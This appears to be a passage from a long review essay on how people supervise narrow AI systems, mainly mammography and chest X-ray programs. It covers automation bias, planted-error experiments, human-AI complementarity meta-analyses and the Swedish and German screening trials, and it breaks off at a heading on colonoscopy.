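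Assuming that the operator and the system make errors independently is generous when both work from the same image. If the operator who is right 85% of the time misjudges half of the cases the system gets wrong, the ratio rises from 3.4 to 5. If the operator correctly judges all the cases the system gets wrong, the ratio falls only to 3.

An operator who can't tell good disagreements from bad ones will overrule the same share of each, so c ÷ f will be only 1.

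### Rare misses

So far, the arithmetic has treated all errors alike, but in screening most cases are healthy and a missed cancer is much worse than a needless recall. Suppose a program reads 10,000 mammograms, of which 60 show cancer. It detects 90% of the cancers and raises a false alarm on 5% of the healthy cases:

- It flags 54 cancers and misses 6.
- It also flags 497 of the 9,940 healthy cases, making 551 alarms in all. About one alarm in ten is true (54 ÷ 551).
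- It clears 9,449 cases, including the 6 missed cancers. That is one miss in about 1,575 cleared cases.

A radiologist rereading cleared images at one a minute would spend about 26 hours for each missed cancer among them. According to Bainbridge, attention fails after half an hour. The radiologist also learns to doubt the system's alarms, because nine out of ten are false.

This program is right in 9,497 of the 10,000 cases, or 95%, like the system in the previous calculation. Suppose the radiologist, working independently, would flag 85% of the cancers and clear 85% of the healthy cases. The program is again right in 77% of their disagreements, but that average hides two very different situations:

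| | Program flags, radiologist would clear | Program clears, radiologist would flag |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | About 431 | About 1,422 |
| Cancers among them | About 8 | About 5 |
| Who is right more often | Radiologist, in 98% | Program, in 99.6% |
| Needless recalls for each cancer found, if all are recalled | About 52 | About 278 |

A radiologist who dismisses an alarm is nearly always right, so experience will seem to justify the habit. But dismissing all these alarms would miss eight cancers the program had found. A hospital willing to recall 100 healthy patients to find one more cancer should follow the program in both columns. In practice, the hospital could do better by using the exact score and the radiologist's degree of confidence, which this example ignores.

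### When advice is worse than full automation

An operator can also combine the system's answer with their own evidence instead of choosing between them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when people do this badly. It shows that the benefit of AI advice equals the value of the new information in it minus a behavioural penalty, the loss from using the advice imperfectly. If the penalty is larger than the value of the information, the person would do better without the advice.

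Their main example of imperfect use is correlation neglect, treating two opinions as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. If the radiologist and the program both flag a scan because of the same shadow, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Suppose a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and a program each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One positive result means a 6.5% chance of disease, but two independent ones mean 83%. A doctor who assumed 83% when both had relied on the same shadow would be far too confident.

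The full model concerns estimating a number, such as the size of a tumour. It measures the quality of information by its precision, τ (tau), which is one divided by the variance of the error. τ₀ is the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τH that of the person's own evidence and τA that of the system's. The overlap, λ (lambda), is the share of the system's evidence that the person already has. The average squared errors are:

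- person alone: 1 ÷ (τ₀ + τH)
- system alone: 1 ÷ (τ₀ + τA)
- person with advice: 1 ÷ T + 2λτA ÷ T², where T = τ₀ + τH + τA

The first term in the last line is the error the person would make if the two sources really were independent. The second is the cost of the overlap, and it disappears when λ is zero. Setting τ₀ and τH to 1 gives these thresholds:

| Overlap (λ) | Advice helps the person if τA is above | System alone is best if τA is above |
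|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 5.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

With little overlap, any advice helps, and the system should work alone only if its evidence is nearly six times as precise as the person's. At an overlap of 0.6, weak advice does harm, and combining the person and system is best only within a fairly narrow range. At 0.8, combining them is never best, because the system alone outperforms the person before its advice becomes useful.

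Amin and colleagues conclude that full automation eventually becomes the better choice as AI improves, if people don't get better at using it. This conclusion depends entirely on the behavioural penalty. A person who weighed the evidence perfectly could never do worse by seeing the advice, and would always add something to the system. The model also leaves out much that matters to a hospital, including changes in the patients or scanners and who is accountable. Nobody has measured the overlap between radiologists and their programs in the way the model requires.

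In the model, the person's skill stays the same, but Bainbridge expects it to decline. If τH falls from 1 to 0.5 while the overlap stays at 0.6, the point at which the system should work alone falls from 1.2 to about 0.55. An organisation that lets its operators' skills decay could therefore reach a point where it would actually do better without them.

Amin and colleagues recommend training AI to predict what people miss, because this reduces the overlap between the two. Bainbridge wanted computers to reason in ways that people could follow, which would tend to increase it. The recommendations conflict because the operator has a different job under each. An operator who combines two sources of evidence benefits from a system that detects what they can't, while one who has to check the system's answer needs to see what it is based on.

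### Disputes within the field

*Managing the risks of artificial general intelligence* (Salmon, Baber and colleagues, 2023) presents the views of ten human factors researchers, who broadly agree that AGI could threaten humanity's existence. They see little evidence that their field is influencing AGI developers, and urge human factors specialists to start working with these developers. In another study, Salmon, Baber and colleagues analysed an imagined combat aircraft controlled by AGI and identified five kinds of risk, including poor performance, goals that don't match people's, and "enfeeblement", which resembles the loss of operators' skills that Bainbridge described.

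The ten researchers disagreed on some points. Nancy Cooke doubted that AGI was possible and preferred reliable systems that each do one thing well. Missy Cummings was more worried about people who trust narrow systems as if they were general, such as Tesla drivers who climb into the back seat. Cummings classed ChatGPT as a narrow system. That label no longer fits its successors, but the warning about drivers doesn't depend on it.

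Endsley argues that people already have trouble with lost skills, attention and understanding, and will as long as they have to correct a system's mistakes, whatever technology it uses. This seems right for narrow systems, which resemble the automation that researchers have studied for decades. It is less certain for general systems, because Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, argue that generative AI goes beyond the conditions under which researchers tested the theory, so nobody knows whether the same effects will persist, intensify or change. A trained radiologist using a mammogram program for one familiar job is much closer to those conditions.

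Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps and ask the user to approve some of them. Users get tired of approving requests and stop reading them closely. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop in which developers train the next system on these tired users' judgements. The same could happen to a narrow system. If radiologists agree too readily with the mammogram program, and its developer retrains it on their opinions, the program will learn its own mistakes as correct answers.

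Hollnagel and Dekker criticize human factors itself for treating people as unreliable machine parts since the 1950s and using training, procedures, design and automation to make them less variable. But designers never foresee everything about real work, and systems keep running because people adapt. In one study they cite, anaesthetists had to reconfigure a new patient monitor before every operation to get a display that let them follow rapid changes in blood pressure. They did this so routinely that they called the result the "normal" screen.

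This criticism applies to the overruling arithmetic, which represents the operator only by an error rate. A radiologist who phones the clinic because two files seem to have been swapped is neither agreeing nor disagreeing with a score, so the calculation leaves out the value of the call. However, Hollnagel and Dekker go too far if they mean that all variability is useful. When two radiologists give different answers about the same image and neither knows more about the patient, at least one is wrong. The argument is most convincing where people have information or options that the system lacks, but Hollnagel and Dekker don't estimate how often that is the case.

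## Controlled experiments on people working with narrow systems

In experiments, wrong advice from a system usually makes people's judgements worse, and a person and a system working together tend to do worse than the better of the two alone. Bainbridge and Endsley would have expected roughly this. But the size of the loss depends on how people and systems share the work, and a few arrangements have produced a gain.

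### The same cases with and without the system

In the basic experiment, people judge the same cases alone and with the system. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had radiologists read a set of screening mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system. The gap gives readers time to forget the images. Since the readers and images stay the same, a consistent change in the answers probably comes from the system. Practice may also contribute if the reading with AI always comes second, so some researchers vary the order.

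Real systems make too few errors for a short experiment to show how people respond to those errors. If a program is wrong in 5% of cases, a radiologist who reads 40 cases will see about two errors. Researchers therefore often plant wrong advice, sometimes by inventing the system's entire output.

A good version of this design also records what people say about the same cases without advice, because people make many of the same errors on their own. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors who saw a wrong AI diagnosis gave that diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the AI's wrong diagnosis was hidden, doctors still gave it in 19 of 47 (40%). The 17-point difference, which could be due to chance, is a better estimate of the advice's effect than the full 57%.

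These experiments leave out much of what makes supervision hard. Half of the mammograms that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used showed cancer, compared with well under 1% in ordinary screening, and a radiologist who finds cancer in half the images has more reason to stay alert. No patient suffers if the radiologist is careless. The experiments are also short. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 papers and found that the typical study had one session with about 30 cases, no practice, and no feedback on which answers were right. Such a session can't show deskilling, or the complacency that may set in after a year of reliable scores. It also gives people little chance to learn where the system is weak. The results could therefore make people look either better or worse than they would be at work.

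### Planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

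| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct over all 40 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

The last column follows from the mix of 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones. Somebody who copied every suggestion would have been right in 70% of cases, which is better than the inexperienced radiologists did. On average they corrected two or three of the 12 wrong suggestions but rejected five or six of the 28 right ones. They were no more likely to correct a wrong suggestion than to reject a right one, so trusting the system too much wasn't their only problem. The very experienced radiologists corrected between five and six wrong suggestions and rejected about five right ones, so they were roughly as accurate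 as the fake system.

Dratsch and colleagues conclude that automation bias affects radiologists at every level of experience. Their figures probably overstate the bias, because the study compares right advice with wrong advice and reports no results without advice. If radiologists working alone would have been right 60% of the time, the right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and the wrong ones lowered the inexperienced group's by about 40, rather than by the full 60-point gap between right and wrong advice. Following wrong advice also isn't always a bias. The suggestions were right in 38 of the 50 cases, so a radiologist who would have been right less often than that working alone had good reason to rely on them.

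*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* does include a comparison without AI. Nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. In some scans the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. Nine readers are too few to prove that experience makes people immune to false alarms, especially since wrong categories did mislead the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment.

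A system can also mislead people by not marking anything. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking experiment in which radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated no cancer. The radiologists looked at those cancers less often and for less time. This is worse for a hospital than a false alarm, which at least prompts someone to look.

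Results in other fields are similar. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that wrong advice lowered clinicians' performance in nearly every study that tested it. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the system suggested the correct diagnosis and 40% when it didn't. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a review of what such findings mean for nuclear regulators, cites an experiment in which junior doctors' accuracy at reading electrocardiograms fell from 57% to 48% when a system gave them deliberately false output.

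The best-known aviation results are much older and concern rule-based automation. According to Stein, pilots in realistic cockpit simulators followed automated recommendations that contradicted their own earlier assessments and other evidence. Some shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert after saying beforehand that they wouldn't. So a hospital can't rely on radiologists' promises, even sincere ones, to treat a score as only one piece of evidence.

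### Whether a person and a system do better together

AI advice that is sometimes wrong could still be worth having if the right advice helps more than the wrong advice harms. Most studies check this by comparing people who have AI advice with people who don't. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, point out that this test is easy when the AI is more accurate than the people, because people can pass it by always following the AI. The harder test is complementarity, which means that the person and the system together do better than either alone.

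*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

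People with AI did better than people without it by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe shows both outcomes with the same interface and equally accurate AI:

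| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People could recognise many birds, so they could tell when the AI had got one wrong. With hotel reviews, they did barely better than chance and had little basis for choosing between the AI's opinion and their own. This fits the arithmetic of overruling, since weaker operators need to be more selective about when they overrule the AI.

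The results behind the average vary a great deal. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on people overseeing AI, notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone show no overall effect. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final choice, so the average mostly describes that arrangement and shouldn't be read as a general law about people and machines.

The pattern has nevertheless appeared with generative AI too. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on the subject, nearly all of them new. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few studies had tested the AI by itself. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage.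 Generative AI isn't narrow, but the same shortfall in such different systems suggests that it depends more on how people use advice than on how the advice is made.

There are exceptions outside medicine. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order, a task planners have long done with mathematical formulas. One group saw a formula's recommendation, and another saw the recommendation of a language model that had received the formula's output. The second group averaged a score of 0.534, about 10% above the better of the first group and the language model working alone (0.484). But *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports that in earlier studies of face matching, where people decide whether two photographs show the same person, people with AI never surpassed the AI alone.

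### How radiologists use a probability

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), a study of chest X-ray reading, gives the most detailed account of how the benefit gets lost. The researchers recruited 227 professional radiologists, most of them through companies that read images remotely for US hospitals. The radiologists judged past cases from Stanford's hospitals in four setups: with the X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history added, with the AI's probabilities of disease added, or with both added. For each possible finding, they gave a probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The researchers scored their answers against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because many of the diseases have no definitive test.

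The AI was CheXpert, a narrow program from 2019 that takes only the X-ray as input. Its AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined its output with the radiologists' unaided judgements reached 0.88, so the output and the judgements each contained information the other lacked.

The radiologists didn't achieve this gain. Seeing the AI's probabilities moved their own estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy did not improve significantly, and they took about 4% longer. The clinical history, which the AI wasn't given, reduced their average error by 4%. The AI's advice improved accuracy in some cases and reduced it in others, and these effects cancelled out on average. It helped when the AI predicted with confidence that a condition was absent or when the radiologist was unsure. It reduced accuracy when the AI's prediction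 was uncertain or when the radiologist was already confident that nothing was wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how radiologists update a probability:

log-odds with AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds without AI)

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds that the condition is present, and the evidence is the logarithm of the factor by which the AI's output should multiply those odds. If someone used all the evidence correctly, b and d would both be 1. In the model that best fitted the radiologists, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so they gave the AI's evidence far too little weight compared with their own.

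The radiologists also showed the correlation neglect in Amin and colleagues' theory, treating their own reading and the AI's output as independent evidence even though both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist looking at a shadow puts the chance of disease at 20%, and the AI's output, taken by itself, would multiply the odds by eight. If the AI had detected something entirely new, the right answer would be 67%. If it had reacted only to the shadow the radiologist had already considered, the right answer would still be 20%. The model predicts that the radiologist will say about 34% either way, which is too low in the first case and too high in the second.

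Counting the same evidence twice could have made the radiologists worse, whereas using the AI too little would, by itself, only have wasted some of its value. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own estimates on average, although correct use of the evidence would have lowered them.

These radiologists gave the system too little weight, while those in the mammogram experiment followed wrong suggestions most of the time. Both findings can be true because the experiments differed. Dratsch's readers saw a single category from a system that had just been right ten times in a row, and the headline figures come from the cases where it was wrong. Agarwal's readers saw probabilities from a real program, with no planted errors. A hospital that replaced a firm suggestion with a probability might therefore reduce blind agreement but lead its radiologists to make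 too little use of good advice.

The effect of AI also varied a lot between radiologists. In Agarwal's experiment, 48% of them improved with it. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analyzed data from 140 of these radiologists on 15 diagnostic tasks. They found that years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who would benefit.

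That seems to conflict with the planted-error experiments, in which experience gave some protection. But those experiments measure the harm from wrong advice, whereas Yu and colleagues measured the net effect of all the advice. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of collapsed lungs, suggests that both results can hold because junior doctors gain most from a correct alert and lose most from a wrong one, which can leave their average benefit close to that of other doctors. Emergency specialists in the same study also improved, by 42.6 points on subtle cases. A hospital therefore shouldn't decide who gets the program by seniority alone. Agarwal and colleagues cite later work in which radiologists with the most realistic beliefs about their own accuracy gained most.

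### Explanations and feedback

A natural remedy is to show people why the system gave its answer. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this with clinicians in 13 US states, who diagnosed patients from written cases and chest X-rays. The researchers deliberately biased some of the AI models, for example by making them treat old age as a sign of pneumonia, and showed some clinicians heat maps as explanations. In theory, a clinician who saw the model relying on something irrelevant should have ignored its advice.

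Explanations mostly didn't protect clinicians from biased AI. Stein reports that accurate AI raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points. Biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance. If accurate advice raises accuracy by 2.9 points and biased advice lowers it by 11.3, the system does more harm than good once it is biased in more than about a fifth of cases (2.9 ÷ 14.2). Explanations may have helped so little partly because heat maps show which parts of an image influenced the AI but not why.

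Across the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations had no significant effect on whether a person and a system together outperformed the better of the two alone. Berger and colleagues think this is because people could rarely find out whether the explanations were any good. Only ten of the 74 papers included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. When people had explanations but no such feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.31. When they had both, it did better by 0.30, although the uncertainty ranged from a loss of 0.18 to a gain of 0.48. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

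These comparisons are between studies, and none of the 74 papers varied feedback within an experiment. The studies that gave feedback may have used tasks that were easier to learn. It is still plausible that feedback helps, which would favour hurricane forecasters over radiologists, who get their feedback much later, if at all. A hospital could shorten the wait by having radiologists practise on old mammograms with known outcomes and the program's score attached. It would have to pay for their time and update the cases when the program changed.

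Telling people about the system's weaknesses in advance may also help. Berger and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Tobias Rieger and others in which this improved joint performance on a dynamic control task, where conditions keep changing while the operator works. Stein similarly says that exposing pilots to deliberate failures of the automation during training works better than warning them that it may fail, although it doesn't remove the bias. But someone has to know the weaknesses before they can teach them, which is often difficult with learned systems.

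### Judging first, and feeling responsible

Endsley's research gave a reason to have radiologists form an opinion before they see the score, but the experiments offer little evidence that this is enough. In one part of the chest X-ray study, 35 radiologists judged 50 patients without AI and then judged the same patients with it. Agarwal and colleagues did this to measure how people update, not to test a remedy, and they report that their main results hold across the parts of the study. Recording an opinion first doesn't stop radiologists from counting the same shadow twice when they see the score. A full second reading of every image, at an average of 2.8 minutes per reading, would also nearly double the work.

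In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists read mammograms, then saw the AI's output and gave reasons for any changes they made. They sometimes changed the category because the AI had pointed out a finding they had missed, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, trust was the main reason. A hospital that keeps a record of the radiologist's first opinion can see how often the radiologist disagrees with the program and who turns out to be right. It can't recover this information once the two opinions have merged.

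Dratsch told RSNA, the North American radiology society, that making users feel accountable for their decisions could reduce automation bias. Stein cites older experiments in which people made fewer errors when they felt personally accountable, but not when they merely had to follow a procedure. Working in teams didn't help either, perhaps because each person assumed that another had checked. Paying people to be accurate seems to work less well than making them feel responsible. Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists a $120 bonus that depended on their accuracy, and it did not significantly change the effect of the AI.

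### Narrowing the choices

All of these remedies try to make people better at deciding when to trust a system. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) removed that decision in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*. They had 1,600 people play a forest-fire game on a grid of 100 tiles. At each step the player put out one burning tile, and the fire then spread at random to some neighbouring tiles.

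An AI agent trained on the game gave every burning tile a value, which the system rescaled to between 0 and 1. The system let the player choose only the best tile or tiles with values close to it, and a setting called ε (epsilon) determined how close. If the three best tiles had values of 1, 0.95 and 0.7, an ε of 0.1 would allow the first two. An ε of 0 would leave essentially no choice, and an ε of 1 would allow every burning tile. The system also added a little randomness, which made it easier to search for the best ε.

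Players alone did much worse than the AI agent. With the best setting, around 0.1, they scored 29.65% better than players with a free choice and 2.31% better than the agent. The meta-analysis found the largest losses when a strong AI was combined with weaker people, but here the combination outperformed both. The limits kept players from bad mistakes while letting them use their own judgement when the agent rated the options about equally.

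The gain over the agent is small, and Straitouri and colleagues appear to have chosen the best setting from the same games in which they measured the gain, which would exaggerate it. The method also has a serious drawback, because a player who correctly sees that the agent has overlooked a tile can't choose that tile. This hardly matters in a game, but a radiologist who knows that two files have been swapped must be able to reject every option on the screen. The hospital would also have to test many settings on people to find the right one, which might change with each new version of the program.

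Narrowing the options suits some tasks better than others. A system could reduce 20 possible treatment plans to the best three and let the planner choose among them. A screening radiologist has only two options, to recall the patient or not, so a system would either make the decision by removing one or give no help by leaving both.

For decisions of that kind, dividing the cases between people and the AI may work better. Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should assess each case, given how radiologists actually behaved and what their time costs. Most cases were best left to the AI alone or to a radiologist who did not see the AI's output. Few were best given to a radiologist using the AI, though many more would be if radiologists learned to combine the evidence correctly.

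The wider evidence for dividing work is encouraging but limited. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. In those three, the combination beat the better of the two by 0.22 on average, but the uncertainty ranged from a loss of 0.42 to a gain of 0.87. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues again found better results where people and AI had different subtasks, but they regard this as a hypothesis to test. A drawback of dividing cases, as with any sorting arrangement, is that no radiologist sees the ones that go to the AI. Trials in live screening are needed to establish whether hospitals can do this safely.

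### Learning from stronger programs

If people can't benefit from a strong system because they can't judge its answers, another approach is to teach them to analyse more like it does. Lisa Schut and colleagues tried this in 2023 with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its neural network for patterns that influenced its choice of moves. They kept those that were rare in human games and that helped a weaker version of the network improve, reasoning that people might also be able to learn what the weaker network could.

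Four of the world's best grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new positions of the same kinds. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Each test had only about a dozen positions, so the smallest gain amounts to one more correct answer, and no comparison group of grandmasters practised without AlphaZero's solutions. Still, this is a rare demonstration that experts can learn something from the internals of a stronger system that their own tradition had not taught them.

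Professional Go offers evidence on a much larger scale, though not from an experiment. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and within a few years any professional could study with a superhuman program. Minkyu Shin and colleagues used such a program to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose markedly once these programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these moves were better than earlier novel moves.

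Some of this improvement may be memorised. A player who copies a program's opening scores well when a similar program rates the moves, but doesn't necessarily understand them. Go players can also try a move, see the program's reply at once and repeat this thousands of times, which is everything Berger and colleagues think people need to learn from AI. Professionals still lose to the strongest programs. They can understand many more of the programs' moves than in 2016, but in a position that neither they nor their teachers have studied, they may still have no way to tell a brilliant move from a mistake.

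## Trials, records and fieldwork from systems in routine use

Radiologists in two large screening programmes have found more breast cancers with AI than without it. In one colonoscopy study, doctors used to working with AI found less when it was switched off, but later studies haven't confirmed this. These results come from real patients over months or years, so they include much that short experiments leave out. They don't show why professionals follow or overrule a system, which researchers can learn only by watching or asking them.

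### The Swedish screening trial

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish breast screening. The MASAI trial randomly assigned women to this double reading or to an AI-supported reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for the 105,915 women analysed, who joined between April 2021 and December 2022.

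The AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. The score determined whether one radiologist read the examination (1 to 9) or two did (10). The radiologists could see the score, and the system also marked suspicious spots on examinations that scored 8 or higher.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, brings together the trial's three published analyses, which supply the detection and workload figures here:

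| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Number of readings | 44% fewer | – |

The increase in detection is well established, with a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 51%. Specificity was the same in both groups, so false alarms did not increase.

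The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years if there is no next one. There were about 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group. The AI group's rate was 0.88 times the other group's, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so AI support could have had any effect from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI support if they could rule out a 20% increase. The result narrowly met that standard, but it doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers.

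The rise in sensitivity is also hard to interpret, because sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening caught, and it goes up whenever screening finds more cancers, including harmless ones. For every 1,000 women, radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers, but only 0.2 fewer turned up between screenings. Doctors would probably have found some of the other 1.2 at the next round. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. The trial can't show how many cancers fall into each group, and Sánchez notes that it did not measure deaths from breast cancer either. It is reassuring that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in situ cancers, which are still confined to the milk ducts and are more likely to be harmless.

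Because the women were assigned at random, the difference in detection almost certainly comes from how the radiologists and the system worked together, not from differences between the women. But the trial tested the whole arrangement at once, so it can't show which part made the difference. The score may have made radiologists look harder at high-risk images, the marks may have pointed them to small tumours, or radiologists reading alone may have taken more care because nobody else would check the image. A hospital that used the same program without the marks, or in a country where one radiologist reads each image anyway, couldn't assume it would get the same result.

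The 44% reduction in workload is a reduction in the number of readings. If each examination used to need two readings, it would now need about 1.1 on average, but radiologists might spend longer on each reading.

### When radiologists choose whether to use the system

Germany also has two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites. For each examination, the radiologists chose whether to report it in their usual software or in a viewer with AI. An examination counted in the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the AI viewer.

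The system tagged 57% of all examinations "normal" in the list of cases waiting to be read. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. A radiologist using the viewer first read the image without help. If they judged it unsuspicious, an alert showed them the suspicious region and prompted them to reconsider.

After statistical correction, 6.7 cancers were detected per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. Without the correction, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, and the AI group had clearly more recalls, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4. The conclusion depends heavily on the correction, which the researchers had to devise because of how radiologists used their freedom to choose.

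Some radiologists read the examinations tagged "normal" in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. As a result, the AI group contained more of the examinations that hardly ever show cancer:

| System's tag | Cancers found in AI group | Cancers found in control group |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20 in 154,891 (0.13 per 1,000) | 25 in 107,164 (0.23 per 1,000) |
| Not normal | 1,659 in 105,848 (15.7 per 1,000) | 1,177 in 93,915 (12.5 per 1,000) |
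| All | 1,679 in 260,739 (6.4 per 1,000) | 1,202 in 201,079 (6.0 per 1,000) |

If AI had made no difference, this mix would have given the AI group about 13% fewer cancers per 1,000 women than the control group. Comparing 6.4 with 6.0 directly therefore probably understates how useful the system was. Among examinations not tagged normal, the detection rate was 25% higher in the AI group.

That 25% isn't a fair estimate either, because radiologists differ in skill and some used the AI viewer much more than others. Eisemann and colleagues estimated how likely each examination was to end up in the AI group, given its tag and which radiologists read it. They gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group. Also adjusting for age, breast density and screening round left the result at 17.6%. In a check where the true effect should have been zero, the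 method gave 0.8%.

This correction is careful, but it can only account for what the data contain. If a radiologist changed software because an image looked odd, the data would not show it. The Swedish trial didn't have this problem, because neither the women nor the radiologists chose which group each woman joined. The German study has the advantage of showing what radiologists do with a system when its use is optional.

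In feedback sessions, radiologists told the researchers why they had switched from the AI viewer to other software for difficult cases. The viewer at first lacked a zoom function that helps with suspicious images. It also didn't share annotations well with other software, which made consensus conferences awkward. These reasons had little to do with whether the radiologists trusted the AI.

The German data also give real figures for how much a human check adds after a system has cleared a case, which earlier sections could only illustrate. Radiologists in the AI group spent an average of 39 seconds on each examination tagged normal. At that speed, reading all 154,891 once takes nearly 1,700 hours, or about 84 hours for each of the 20 cancers. These examinations also led to 1,905 recalls, about 95 for each cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read them, detection would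 still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, with 15% fewer recalls. However, the calculation leaves out cancers that both the system and the radiologists missed, which come to light only later.

Radiologists in the control group found cancer in normal-tagged examinations nearly twice as often as radiologists in the AI group did. The "normal" tag may have made the AI group less attentive, which would be automation bias. But the numbers are small, and the radiologists' choice of software may also have affected them.

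Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts from the safety net in routine work. They changed their minds after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, and overruled the other 1,156. Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the second reader might have caught some. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts also pointed to cancer. Finding out will take two to three years of follow-up, so for now the radiologists can't learn from those decisions.

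The two studies reached similar results with different software and different ways of dividing the work, but they differed in the kind of cancer the radiologists found. Of the one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women in Germany, 0.6 was in situ. The increase in invasive cancers was 7.8%, which could be due to chance. The German result is therefore weaker evidence that the extra detections help women. Some of the German study's authors work for Vara, which makes the system.

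### Colonoscopy with the system switched off

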